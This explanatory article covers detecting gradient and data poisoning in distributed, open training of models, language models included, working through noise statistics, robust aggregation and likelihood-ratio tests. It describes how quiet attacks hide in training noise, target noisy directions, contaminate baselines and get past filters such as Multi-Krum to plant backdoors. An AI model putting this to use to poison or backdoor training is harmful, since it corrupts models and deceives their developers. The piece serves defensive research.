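# Detecting gradient poisoning in noisy stochastic gradient training

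## What a poisoned gradient is and why training noise can hide it

In gradient poisoning, an attacker alters the gradients, the signals from which a machine-learning model learns, so that training drifts toward a result the attacker prefers. The resulting model may perform worse in general (an untargeted attack) or misbehave only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger (a backdoor). Gradients vary at random even without an attack, so a slight alteration can be hidden in that variation. Whether a defender would notice depends on the size of the alteration relative to the random variation, how many gradients the defender can combine, and whether the defender knows where to look.

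Open training runs have made gradient poisoning a practical problem, because their organisers cannot vouch for every machine that sends them gradients. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links, with participants who could join and leave freely. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

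### How a model learns from noisy gradients

A model contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on a given piece of data, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss low. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter; each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter the opposite way:

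new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the parameters. If a parameter's gradient entry is 1.0 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.01.

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the entire dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and uses the result, a stochastic gradient, as an estimate of the exact one. Even without poisoning, the estimates from two batches differ because the batches contain different examples. One may hold more legal documents and the other more recipes. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains that the estimate, averaged over all possible batches, equals the exact gradient, and that its variance is inversely proportional to the batch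 size if the examples are drawn independently. The standard deviation, written σ and called gradient noise from here on, therefore falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it.

Over many steps the noise largely cancels, because it pushes one way as often as the other, while a poisoned gradient pushes the same way every time. Small pushes can therefore add up to an effect that is useful to the attacker, but their consistent direction also gives the defender a pattern to detect.

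### Many workers, one update

Large training runs divide the computation among many workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a setup in which a central parameter server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own random sample and returns it, and the server combines the n vectors into one update using an aggregation rule, by default a plain average. Some number m of the workers may be malicious, or "Byzantine" in the literature. These workers can send any vector, and the literature usually assumes that they can see the honest gradients and coordinate with each other.

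Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious worker can force any weighted sum with non-zero weights to equal any vector it chooses. To control a plain average of n workers, it multiplies its target by n and subtracts the sum of what the others sent. Suppose nine honest workers report values for one parameter that add up to 9.0, and the tenth wants the average to be −1.0. It sends −10 − 9 = −19. The total becomes −10 and the average −1.0, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

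Such an attack is powerful but easy to detect. If honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then −19 is forty standard deviations from the mean, and even a very simple threshold would catch it. Poisoned vectors that look like honest ones are harder to detect.

### False gradients and false data

An attacker must control the computation of a gradient to send an arbitrary vector. Many attackers can only slip examples into the training data, and an honest machine then computes gradients on those examples correctly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, call the first a gradient attack and the second data poisoning. They regard gradient attacks as intuitively more harmful, since the attacker can adapt to what happens during training, but also as more likely to arouse suspicion. A data poisoner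 can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation on it was correct.

For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, an attacker who can only poison data can be as powerful as one who can manipulate gradients directly. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for a setting where participants train personal models around a shared one. In that setting, any gradient attack that converges to a fixed vector has a data-poisoning counterpart that steers the shared model to the same place.

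Neural networks do not have convex losses, and being able to supply only data, rather than false gradients, does limit an attacker there. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers in an image of that size, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so many malicious gradients may correspond to no image at all. The attacker in the experiments knew the model's weights and crafted new images at every step, searching for ones whose gradients came close to a chosen malicious gradient. With plain SGD and averaging, false gradients amounting to 1 percent of each batch kept accuracy near 10 percent, the level of random guessing. Poisoned images at the same 1 percent made three runs out of four diverge. With Adam, an optimiser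 that normalises the size of each update, false gradients still reduced the model to guessing, but poisoned images, even at 20 percent of the batch, lowered the best accuracy only from about 67 percent to between 61 and 63 percent, though training took several times longer to reach that accuracy. Data poisoning can thus be as severe as a gradient attack, but it succeeded less often, and this attacker had far more access than someone who plants documents on the web.

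Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that, for convex losses, malicious workers can also damage performance on unseen data more than poisoned data can. One reason is that a malicious worker can watch the exchange and switch behaviour mid-run, whereas a data poisoner in their model fixes the dataset beforehand. This does not contradict the equivalence result, which covers only attacks that converge and concerns only where the shared model ends up, given fixed honest data.

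To detect either kind of attack, the defender looks for a shift in the average gradient. A malicious worker sends its own vectors, which the defender can compare with those of other workers. But poisoned examples scattered through a central dataset enter every worker's batches, so the defender has to get a clean gradient for comparison from somewhere else.

### A shift of 0.1 in noise of 0.5

For a single parameter, honest batches might give gradient values scattered around 1.0 with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, while poisoned batches give values scattered around 0.9 with the same spread. The mean shift δ is then 0.1, and the shift-to-noise ratio is r = δ/σ = 0.2.

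If a worker reports 0.8 and the noise is Gaussian, a poisoned batch is only about 6 percent more likely than an honest one to have produced that value. A defender who called everything below 0.95 poisoned would be right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Averaging changes the odds. The average of N independent values scatters by only σ/√N, while the distance between the two means stays at 0.1.

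| Values averaged | Scatter of the average | Distance between the means, in units of that scatter | Correct verdicts with a threshold at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 10 | all but about 3 in 10 million |

The distance in the third column is the detectability index, D. It equals r√N here, or r√T with one value from each of T independent training steps.

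These figures, and later calculations without a cited source, are worked examples that assume independent Gaussian noise. Detection is harder in real training. The parameters change after every step, so the honest mean does not stay at 1.0, and the defender has to estimate it, possibly from gradients that already contain poison. Honest workers with different data also have different means. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the attacker chooses which combination of them to push.

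Averaging over all workers makes poisoning harder to detect because honest workers dilute the shift. If a tenth of the workers are malicious, the average centres on 0.99, and the shift shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Reaching D = 10 then takes 250,000 values instead of 2,500. Averaging each worker's values separately preserves the full shift, but the defender must then run many tests at once, and in an open run a participant may leave before the defender has collected enough values.

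### Two meanings of signal-to-noise

Papers on training noise use "signal" in two different senses. In attack detection, the signal is the shift that the attacker adds, and the relevant quantity is r. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses this sense when it measures an attack in standard deviations of the honest updates.

The gradient noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues compares noise with the true gradient, which is the signal for someone tuning a training run. In its simple form, it is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient, and it roughly predicts the largest useful batch size. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a related measure, the variance-to-norm ratio, in a sufficient condition for resisting malicious workers.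 This ratio is the noise of an honest gradient divided by the length of the true gradient. Both measures grow as the honest signal becomes less clear, but neither includes the attack.

In the one-parameter example, the variance-to-norm ratio is 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. Suppose training continues until the honest mean has dropped to 0.1 and the poisoned mean to 0.0, with the noise still at 0.5. The variance-to-norm ratio has risen tenfold, to 5, but r is still 0.2, so the attack is as visible as before. However, each poisoned gradient now removes all of the expected progress on this parameter, up from a tenth at the start. Real runs tend to move in this direction, since McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale increases as the loss falls. Blanchard and colleagues warn that malicious workers can exploit the noise to bias the update wherever the true gradient is small relative to the noise.

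The difference between the two quantities grows with the number of parameters. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d, all of which counts toward the variance-to-norm ratio. A test along one known direction is affected only by the noise in that direction, which is about σ. For a million equally noisy parameters, the two noise levels differ by a factor of 1,000, so a defender who knows the direction of a push may still detect it when the gradients as a whole look very noisy.

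### What the attacker trades

A larger shift does more harm per step but is easier to detect. Doubling δ doubles how far each poisoned gradient moves the parameter. It also cuts the number of values the defender needs to a quarter, because reaching a given D takes (D/r)² values.

The same square law appears in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026), which analyses a detector based on how far several models diverge from one another. When a fraction p of the participants add a constant bias b to their updates, the expected divergence rises in proportion to p(1 − p)‖b‖², and the total over T rounds grows in proportion to T. According to the analysis, coordinated participants can offset part of the rise by sending unusually uniform updates, which reduce the variance.

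Displacement is only a rough proxy for harm. For a backdoor, which need not disturb ordinary performance, it can be a poor one.

### Detecting, identifying and limiting harm

An average of 0.99 where the defender expected 1.0 is evidence that something is wrong in the pool of workers, but it doesn't show which worker is responsible. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) gives the number of copies of a gradient needed to detect a fault and to identify its source. Several workers compute the gradient of the same data point, so sampling noise drops out and honest answers must agree. If at most m workers are malicious, m + 1 copies are enough to detect a fault, because at least one copy is honest and a false one will disagree with it. Identifying the source takes 2m + 1 copies, enough for the honest ones to form a majority.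 With one malicious worker, for example, two conflicting copies prove a fault and a third shows which worker caused it.

Even when a statistical test correctly detects a shift in the gradients, it takes other evidence to show that the shift was an attack. Guerraoui and colleagues list software bugs, lost numerical precision and mislabelled data as sources of wrong gradients, alongside deliberate forgery. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a participant with outlying data may hold a minority view, and that discarding such data may be unethical.

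A defender can also limit the harm without detecting an attack or identifying the attackers, by replacing the average with an aggregation rule that extreme vectors cannot dominate. The median of ten values, for example, barely changes when one of them becomes −19. Boudou and colleagues study another rule, which averages the n − m gradients that agree most closely. This rule drops m gradients in every round even when no worker is malicious, so dropping a worker's gradient doesn't prove that the worker is malicious.

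Boudou and colleagues also state that, whatever the m malicious workers send, a robust rule guarantees that the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients in their noisiest direction. The constant κ depends on the rule but cannot be lower than m/(n − 2m). With 10 malicious workers among 100, that minimum is 0.125, so the tightest possible guarantee allows an error of about 0.35 standard deviations. In the one-parameter example, that is roughly 0.18 per step. Ten workers reporting values around 0.9 would shift even a plain average by only 0.01. The guarantee rules out the attack that sends −19, but it allows errors many times larger than the quiet attack causes.

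## Estimating the shift and the noise

The one-parameter example assumed that the shift (0.1) and the noise (0.5) were known. In a real run the defender has to estimate both, using the same model parameters, batch size and direction for each, because the ratio r = δ/σ can change with any of the three. The apparent size of the shift depends on what the attacker controls and how much of the training the defender can see.

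### The shift at each level of observation

A malicious worker can choose δ freely. A defender who receives every worker's gradient separately sees the full shift δ in that worker's values, against the noise σ of a single worker. A defender who sees only the plain average of n workers, a fraction f of them malicious, sees a mixture. The average centres on (1 − f) × honest mean + f × (honest mean + δ), so it moves by fδ. Averaging also reduces the noise, to σ/√n, and since f = m/n the ratio becomes

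r of the average = fδ ÷ (σ/√n) = (m/√n) × δ/σ

With 10 malicious workers among 100, m/√n equals 1, and the attack is exactly as easy to detect in the average as in one malicious worker's own gradients. In the one-parameter example, both methods need 2,500 steps, which produce 250,000 pooled values across the 100 workers. With fewer than √n malicious workers, the attack is harder to detect in the average than in a malicious worker's own gradients. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the workers' gradients but hides the individual ones. This protects the participants' privacy but leaves the defender with only the average.

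For poisoned data, let Δ be the difference between the average gradients of poisoned and clean examples, and let s be the standard deviation of single-example gradients. If a fraction p of the examples is poisoned, the mean gradient of a batch shifts by pΔ. The noise in the mean of a batch of B examples is s/√B, so the ratio of shift to noise is r = p√B × Δ/s.

| What the defender sees | r for malicious workers | r for poisoned examples spread over all workers |
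|---|---|---|
| Single examples | none: a false gradient need not come from any example | Δ/s, for a poisoned example |
| One worker's gradient, from b examples | δ/σ, for a malicious worker | p√b × Δ/s |
| The average of n workers, from B = nb examples | (m/√n) × δ/σ | p√B × Δ/s |

Suppose p is 0.1 percent, the per-example difference is one standard deviation, and each batch holds 1,024 examples. The shift is then 0.001s, the noise is s/32, and r is about 0.032 per step. A batch contains one poisoned example on average, and about 36 percent of batches contain none. This variation raises the noise variance by only about 0.1 percent. If 16 workers split the batch evenly, each worker's gradient has an r of only 0.008.

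When a defender inspects single examples, each poisoned example deviates by the full Δ, without the factor p, so r is 1 instead of 0.032. However, only one example in 1,000 is poisoned. With a per-example difference of one standard deviation, a threshold at three standard deviations would flag about 23 of the 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, along with about 1,350 clean ones. If the difference were five standard deviations, a threshold at four would flag about 840 poisoned examples and 32 clean ones, while r for the batch average would still be only 0.16. Inspecting single examples therefore helps most when poisoned examples are rare but each differs strongly from the clean ones.

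Knowing where examples came from helps detect even inconspicuous poison. If all 1,000 poisoned examples came from one website, the average over that website's examples would lie about 32 standard deviations from the clean mean, compared with only one for the average over the whole million.

The finished model contains the sum of all updates. If honest gradients did not depend on the parameters, a shift would be as detectable in the model's final displacement as in all the gradients of the run together. But the defender does not know where honest training would have ended, and in a neural network a small early difference changes every later gradient, so two honest runs can end far apart. A defender who has only the finished model usually has to test its behaviour, and overall accuracy is a weak test. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri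 and colleagues, 2025) simulated training in which no party can inspect the gradients, and found that shifted gradients could plant backdoors in linear models while average test accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percent.

### Measuring the shift of a candidate attack

A defender can measure the shift that a plausible attack would cause, though not the shift from an attack that has not been found. Using a frozen copy of the model, the defender computes the average gradient for a set of poisoned examples and for a set of clean ones, then takes the component of their difference along the direction that the planned test will use. With 10,000 examples in each set, the standard error of that component is about 0.014s.

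The length of the difference vector is a much worse estimate of the shift, because it adds up the small errors in all the parameters. In a model with a million equally noisy parameters, two averages over 10,000 clean examples each would differ by a vector about 14s long, even though the true shift is zero. Choosing a direction from the same examples used to measure the shift introduces the same error, so the defender should choose the direction with half of the examples and measure the shift with the other half.

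The measurement also goes out of date. As a model learns to fit the poisoned examples, their gradients shrink, so Δ may be large at one checkpoint and small at a later one. An attacker who controls when the examples arrive can concentrate them in part of the run, which raises p there and lowers it elsewhere.

### How closely poisoned data can imitate a false gradient

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved an equivalence between false gradients and poisoned data, but it holds only for convex losses. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that when Farhadkhani's team attacked a neural network, they let the attacker manipulate the inputs of its last layer. That amounts to attacking a logistic regression, which is also convex.

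In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker knew the aggregation rule but not the honest batch, and estimated the honest gradients from a separate sample of similar data. The attacker had three target gradients. The first reversed the direction of the average update, and the second made the update perpendicular to the honest gradient. The third, the "Little Is Enough" attack of Baruch and colleagues, subtracted a multiple of each parameter's standard deviation from the honest mean. Under plain SGD and averaging, all three attacks succeeded when false gradients made up 1 percent of the batch. When the attacker used poisoned images instead, only Little Is Enough made training diverge. The other two attacks, with poisoned images at 1 percent, slowed training slightly at most.

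The same attack also got past a filter. Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule from Blanchard and colleagues, averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate 10 percent of malicious gradients. At 5 percent contamination, false Little Is Enough gradients still cut the best validation accuracy to 15 percent, while reversing gradients left it at 63 percent. When the attack used poisoned images instead of false gradients, the filter kept 91 percent of the Little Is Enough images and almost none of the reversing ones, and the former again reduced accuracy drastically. The team also found settings in which the filter kept most of the poison but the poison did the model little harm, so the share of poison that passes a filter does not measure the damage.

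In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attack did most harm when the "images" could contain any numbers at all, less when they had to be valid pixel values, and less again when each had to lie very close to a real photograph. The attack also harmed a small vision transformer, a type of network closer to today's language models, but far less and only at higher contamination. The computation needed to search for the images kept the team from trying larger models. A defender who assumes that the attacker can produce any δ will therefore overestimate the threat to a run in which outsiders can contribute only data, but these experiments do not show by how much for a language model trained on text.

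### Measuring the noise

A d × d covariance matrix Σ describes the noise in the gradient of a model with d parameters. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each gradient component across examples, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs of components. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, and its square root is the single-example noise s in that direction.

For a batch of B independently drawn examples, the covariance is Σ/B. If batches are drawn without replacement from a dataset of N examples, the factor 1/B becomes 1/B − 1/N, according to McCandlish and colleagues. This correction reduces the covariance by 0.1 percent for a batch of 1,024 from a million examples, and by 10 percent for a batch of 5,000 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

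To estimate σ along a known direction u, the defender freezes the parameters, draws K batches of the training size, and computes the component of each batch's gradient along u. The standard deviation of these K numbers is the estimate. If the noise is Gaussian, its relative error is about 1/√(2K), or 7 percent for 100 batches and 2 percent for 1,000. The defender needs to store only one number per batch. Estimating the full noise covariance matrix would be infeasible for a large model. With a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, and K batches show variation in at most K − 1 directions. In all remaining directions, the estimated noise would be zero and r would appear infinite.

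A data-parallel run also provides an estimate of the total noise with almost no extra computation. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, where G is the true gradient, B is the batch size, and the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the gradient's variances over all parameters. McCandlish and colleagues measure the squared length at two batch sizes, typically using one worker's gradient and the average of all workers' gradients, and solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). Suppose the squared length averages 5.0 for batches of 64 and 1.25 for batches of 1,024. Dividing the difference of 3.75 by 1/64 − 1/1,024 gives a trace of 256, so |G|² is 1. Single estimates are very noisy, and the ratio of two noisy numbers is biased, so they average each quantity over many steps before dividing one by the other.

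### The gradient noise scale

The simple form of the noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|², which is 256 in the example just given. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the total noise has the same length as the true gradient.

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, a published noise scale gives a first guess at r of c × √(d × B / noise scale), where c is the length of the push as a fraction of the true gradient's length. In a model with a million parameters and a batch size equal to the noise scale, a push of 0.1 percent of the gradient's length would have an r of 1 along its own direction. Real noise differs greatly between directions, so this guess can be wrong by a large factor.

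The noise scale changes considerably during a run. McCandlish and colleagues report the following values early in training and averaged over a run.

| Task | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images | 400 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection), images | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Billion Word (a text collection), tokens | 1,000 | 150,000 |

Late in ImageNet training, the noise scale reached hundreds of thousands and even millions. Lowering the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 in the middle of a run raised the noise scale 16-fold, and restoring the ratio brought it back down. A jump in the noise scale is therefore not evidence of poisoning unless the defender has ruled out an ordinary change in learning rate or batch size.

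Measurements on larger language models agree less well with the theory. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) applied the two-batch estimator to checkpoints of two open language models from the OLMo family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared single documents with batches of 64, averaged over 4,096 batches of unseen data, and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals. They separately continued training from each checkpoint with different batch sizes to measure the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches use data less efficiently. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly during training and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not clearly follow the same trend.

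Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale is an unreliable guide to batch size. They say this is because choosing a batch size this way assumes plain SGD and a loss that curves equally in all directions. A defender needs neither assumption, because the trace measures total noise whether or not it predicts the best batch size. Estimates of |G|² are uncertain, however, and some of their single estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a squared length. They also count documents, whereas McCandlish and colleagues count tokens, so a defender has to convert between the two before comparing the figures.

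### Heavy tails

The calculations so far assume that the noise has finite variance. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian one, and if the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite and σ, r and D have no meaning. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that gradient noise has such a tail. They modeled the noise with α-stable distributions, which are Gaussian when α = 2 and have infinite variance when α is lower. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets and found strongly non-Gaussian noise in every configuration, with larger batches making little difference.

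If gradient noise is α-stable with 1 < α < 2, averaging helps a defender less than it would under Gaussian noise. The scatter of an average of N values shrinks in proportion to N^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, a defender needs 1,000 values for the tenfold reduction that 100 values achieve under Gaussian noise.

Şimşekli and colleagues assumed the same α and the same scale for every parameter, but pooled values from parameters with very different variances look heavy-tailed even if each parameter's noise is Gaussian. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) separated the two cases by freezing small image networks and computing 5,000 batch gradients, mostly with 100 examples per batch. For an untrained network with 62,006 parameters on CIFAR-10, they first compared all parameters within each batch. A power law, which is heavy-tailed, fitted 82 percent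 of batches, and a Gaussian fitted 0.3 percent. When they instead followed each parameter from batch to batch, a Gaussian fitted 67 percent of parameters and a power law fitted none.

A detector that adds up evidence over time is affected by the variation from batch to batch, so the findings of Xie and colleagues favour the Gaussian approximation, but they do not establish it. Xie and colleagues tested at the 5 percent level, which should accept about 95 percent of truly Gaussian parameters, and the share accepted stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. (Their written rule for reading the p-values is reversed, but the reported percentages match the standard rule.) Their 5,000 batches are also too few to show how often the noise produces a one-in-a-million value, and that frequency is needed to design a detector with a very low false-alarm rate.

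Two other replies question the inference to infinite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that fitting an α-stable distribution assumes an infinite-variance family from the start, and reports that the noise behaves as Gaussian once batches are large enough. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) reports that finite-variance noise can by itself give the parameters a heavy-tailed distribution if the strength of the noise depends on the parameters. Extreme parameter values during a run therefore do not prove that the gradients have infinite variance.

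The evidence from language models is less reassuring. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, 2019) compared BERT, an early language model, with ResNet-50, an image network. They froze each at its starting parameters and measured the length of the noise vector for every batch. The variance estimate for ResNet-50 settled as the sample grew, but the estimate for BERT still had not settled near ten million samples. BERT's noise did become more concentrated as training went on, so the starting point may be the worst case.

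When Merrill and colleagues plotted their estimates of the trace for OLMo, each based largely on the gradient of a single document, the values looked exponentially distributed, so the typical deviation was about as large as the mean. These estimates would hardly vary if millions of parameters had independent Gaussian noise of equal strength. An exponential distribution has a finite variance, but the team chose it by eye from plots that left out the most extreme 2 percent of values.

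For large batches, the finite-variance assumption thus looks reasonable for image networks but unproven for language models. A defender can check it on a given run by computing σ from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 batches. If the estimate keeps rising, capping extreme values before averaging restores a finite variance, though it also hides part of any large shift.

### Unequal, correlated and contaminated noise

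Even when the variance is finite, a defender who averages over directions can get σ badly wrong. Xie and colleagues found that the variances along the main directions of the noise follow a power law, with the k-th largest roughly proportional to k^(−1.3) in their small convolutional network. On that curve, σ is about 89 times as large along the noisiest direction as along the thousandth, so the same push has an r about 89 times smaller along the noisiest. A defender who used the average variance of those thousand directions would overstate r about 17-fold along the noisiest and understate it about fivefold along the thousandth. An attacker who knows the covariance can choose a noisy direction, so the defender should measure σ along each direction of interest.

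Correlation between steps biases the estimate, and the defender cannot detect this by repeating batches at frozen parameters. If each step's noise has a correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, the variance of a long average is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the steps were independent. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so a defender who assumes independence overstates D by a factor of 1.7. Documents from one source that arrive together can produce such a correlation. Momentum, a running average of past gradients that some workers send in place of fresh ones, produces a stronger one. At the common setting of 0.9, the factor is 19. Sampling without replacement has the opposite effect, because an example used in one batch cannot return until the next pass through the data. The defender can allow for both effects by averaging the gradients in blocks of,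 for example, 100 steps and measuring how much the block averages vary. The blocks must be recent, because noise like BERT's changes during training and an early value of σ soon becomes inaccurate.

The baseline may already contain poison. If a fraction q of the reference gradients carries the same shift, the measured difference is (1 − q)δ instead of δ. When a tenth of the workers are malicious, comparing a malicious worker with the average of all workers reduces a shift of 0.1 to 0.09, which hardly matters. But if the attacker poisoned the baseline period at the same rate as the rest of the run, the expected difference between the two periods is zero, and averaging more gradients will not reveal the poisoning.

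Contamination also inflates σ, negligibly for quiet attacks but greatly for crude ones. In the earlier case of nine honest values around 1.0 and a tenth at −19, the standard deviation of all ten values is about 6. The false value is therefore only about three standard deviations from the mean of all ten, instead of forty honest standard deviations from the honest mean. A more extreme value would not change this, because none of ten values can lie more than three of their own standard deviations from their mean. Using the median instead of the mean, and the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation, prevents crude attacks from being masked in this way.

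Detecting a small shift that is present throughout training requires a reference the attacker could not alter, such as gradients computed on trusted data at the same parameters. The reference is also noisy. If it is computed from as many examples as the gradients being tested, the difference between them has √2 times the noise of the tested gradients alone, and r falls by about 30 percent. The trusted data must also resemble the training data, since any ordinary difference between the two produces a shift that looks like an attack.

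## Calculating how long a test needs when the direction is known

With estimates of δ and σ, the defender can calculate how many training steps a test needs to tell an attack from chance. The simplest case is a constant push along a direction the defender knows, perhaps because an earlier attack used it or because the defender built a candidate attack and measured where it pushes. At each step, the defender takes the component of the gradient along that direction and subtracts the honest mean at the current parameters. The remainder, x, has mean 0 in honest training and mean δ under attack, with standard deviation σ in both cases. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent and Gaussian, that σ stays constant, and that the defender fixes the number of steps, T, in advance.

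### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the observed values are under attack than in honest training. For a single Gaussian value it is exp(δx/σ² − δ²/2σ²). For T independent values the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log likelihood ratio = r × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/σ − Tr²/2

In the one-parameter example, a reported value of 0.8 gives a logarithm of 0.06, which is the 6 percent difference in probability calculated there.

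Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, that flagging every outcome whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold k gives the highest power possible at that false-alarm rate. If another test has the same false-alarm rate, then in honest training the outcomes that only the likelihood-ratio test flags have the same total probability as the outcomes that only the other test flags. An attack multiplies the probability of each outcome in the first group by more than k, and of each outcome in the second group by at most k. The likelihood-ratio test is therefore at least as likely to detect the attack.

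The formula above depends on the observations only through their sum, so the best test adds up the values of x and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Neyman and Pearson showed that, in this Gaussian case, the same test is best for every positive δ, so the defender has to know which way the attacker pushes but not how hard. If the sign of δ is unknown, no single test is best. The defender can then raise an alarm when the total is either too high or too low, splitting the false alarms between the two, which requires about 11 percent more steps at error rates of 1 percent.

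### The detectability index

Over T steps the shifts add up to Tδ, but the standard deviation of the total grows only to σ√T. Their ratio is the detectability index:

D = Tδ ÷ (σ√T) = r√T

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proves a similar result for SGD without assuming independent steps. The paper splits each batch gradient into its expected value, given the training history, and a random remainder. A consistent expected gradient moves the model's predictions in proportion to T. The remainder averages zero whatever came before, so the cross terms between steps vanish, and its effect grows no faster than √T as long as its variance stays bounded. The paper aims to explain why networks learn real patterns faster than noise, but a constant poisoned shift is also part of the expected gradient and accumulates in the same way.

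If the alarm threshold lies z standard deviations above the honest mean, the power is Φ(D − z), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent requires z = 2.33, and a power of 99 percent requires D to exceed z by 2.33. The defender therefore needs D ≈ 4.65 and T = (4.65/r)² steps.

| r per step | 5% false alarms, 95% power | 1% false alarms, 99% power | 100 tests at once: 1% false alarms overall, 99% power for each |
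|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 87 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 2,165 | 3,650 |
| 0.032 | 10,600 | 21,100 | 35,700 |
| 0.01 | 108,000 | 216,000 | 365,000 |

A threshold halfway between the two means makes both error rates equal to Φ(−D/2), and no test can make both lower. This error rate is 31 percent at D = 1, 16 percent at D = 2 and 1 percent at D = 4.65.

The average log likelihood ratio during an attack is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much evidence the observations provide. After T steps, it equals Tr²/2, or D²/2. At r = 0.1, each step contributes 0.005, so 2,165 steps add up to 10.8. The data from a typical attack are then about 50,000 times more probable under attack than under honest training.

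If one training run in 1,000 were under attack, only about 9 percent of the runs flagged by a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be attacked. At the same rate, a defender who divided an honest run of 216,500 steps into 100 consecutive tests would expect one false alarm. Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to balance false alarms against missed detections, since the right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

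### The data-poisoning case

In the earlier example with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned and batches of 1,024, r was 0.032, so the test takes about 21,100 steps. In that time the model processes 21.6 million examples, of which about 21,600 are poisoned.

Batch size does not change these totals, because a batch four times as large doubles r and cuts the number of steps to a quarter. If every example were a 4,096-token document, the test would use about 89 billion tokens, or about 8 percent of Covenant-72B's training data.

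The examples have to be new, however. In a dataset of one million examples with the same share of poison, D for the whole dataset is 1. At fixed parameters, further passes add no information, because each example gives the same gradient again. In real training the parameters change between passes, so a repeated example may add a little, but 21 passes over one million examples give far less information than 21 million new examples. Litman and Guo note a related problem for another of their results, which is that a batch the model has already trained on is no longer independent of the parameters.

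### Many workers and an estimated baseline

Testing each worker separately makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a defender tested 100 honest workers at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent each, at least one would trigger an alarm 63 percent of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It remains valid when the tests are correlated, because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

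With 100 workers, each test gets a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations, the required D rises to 6.05, and at r = 0.1 the test takes about 3,650 steps instead of 2,165. The number of steps grows slowly after that, reaching about 5,000 with 10,000 workers.

These figures give a 99 percent chance of catching one particular malicious worker. If ten of the 100 workers are malicious and push equally hard, and the defender needs to catch only one of them, a power of 37 percent per worker is enough, and the test takes about 1,150 steps. A single test on the average of all 100 workers takes 2,165 steps in this case.

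These calculations assume that the defender knows the honest mean exactly. If the defender instead estimates it at each step from k honest workers, the variance of the difference is σ²(1 + 1/k), and the test needs 1 + 1/k times as many steps. A single test at r = 0.1 then needs 4,330 steps with one honest worker, about 2,400 with nine, and 2,187 with 99.
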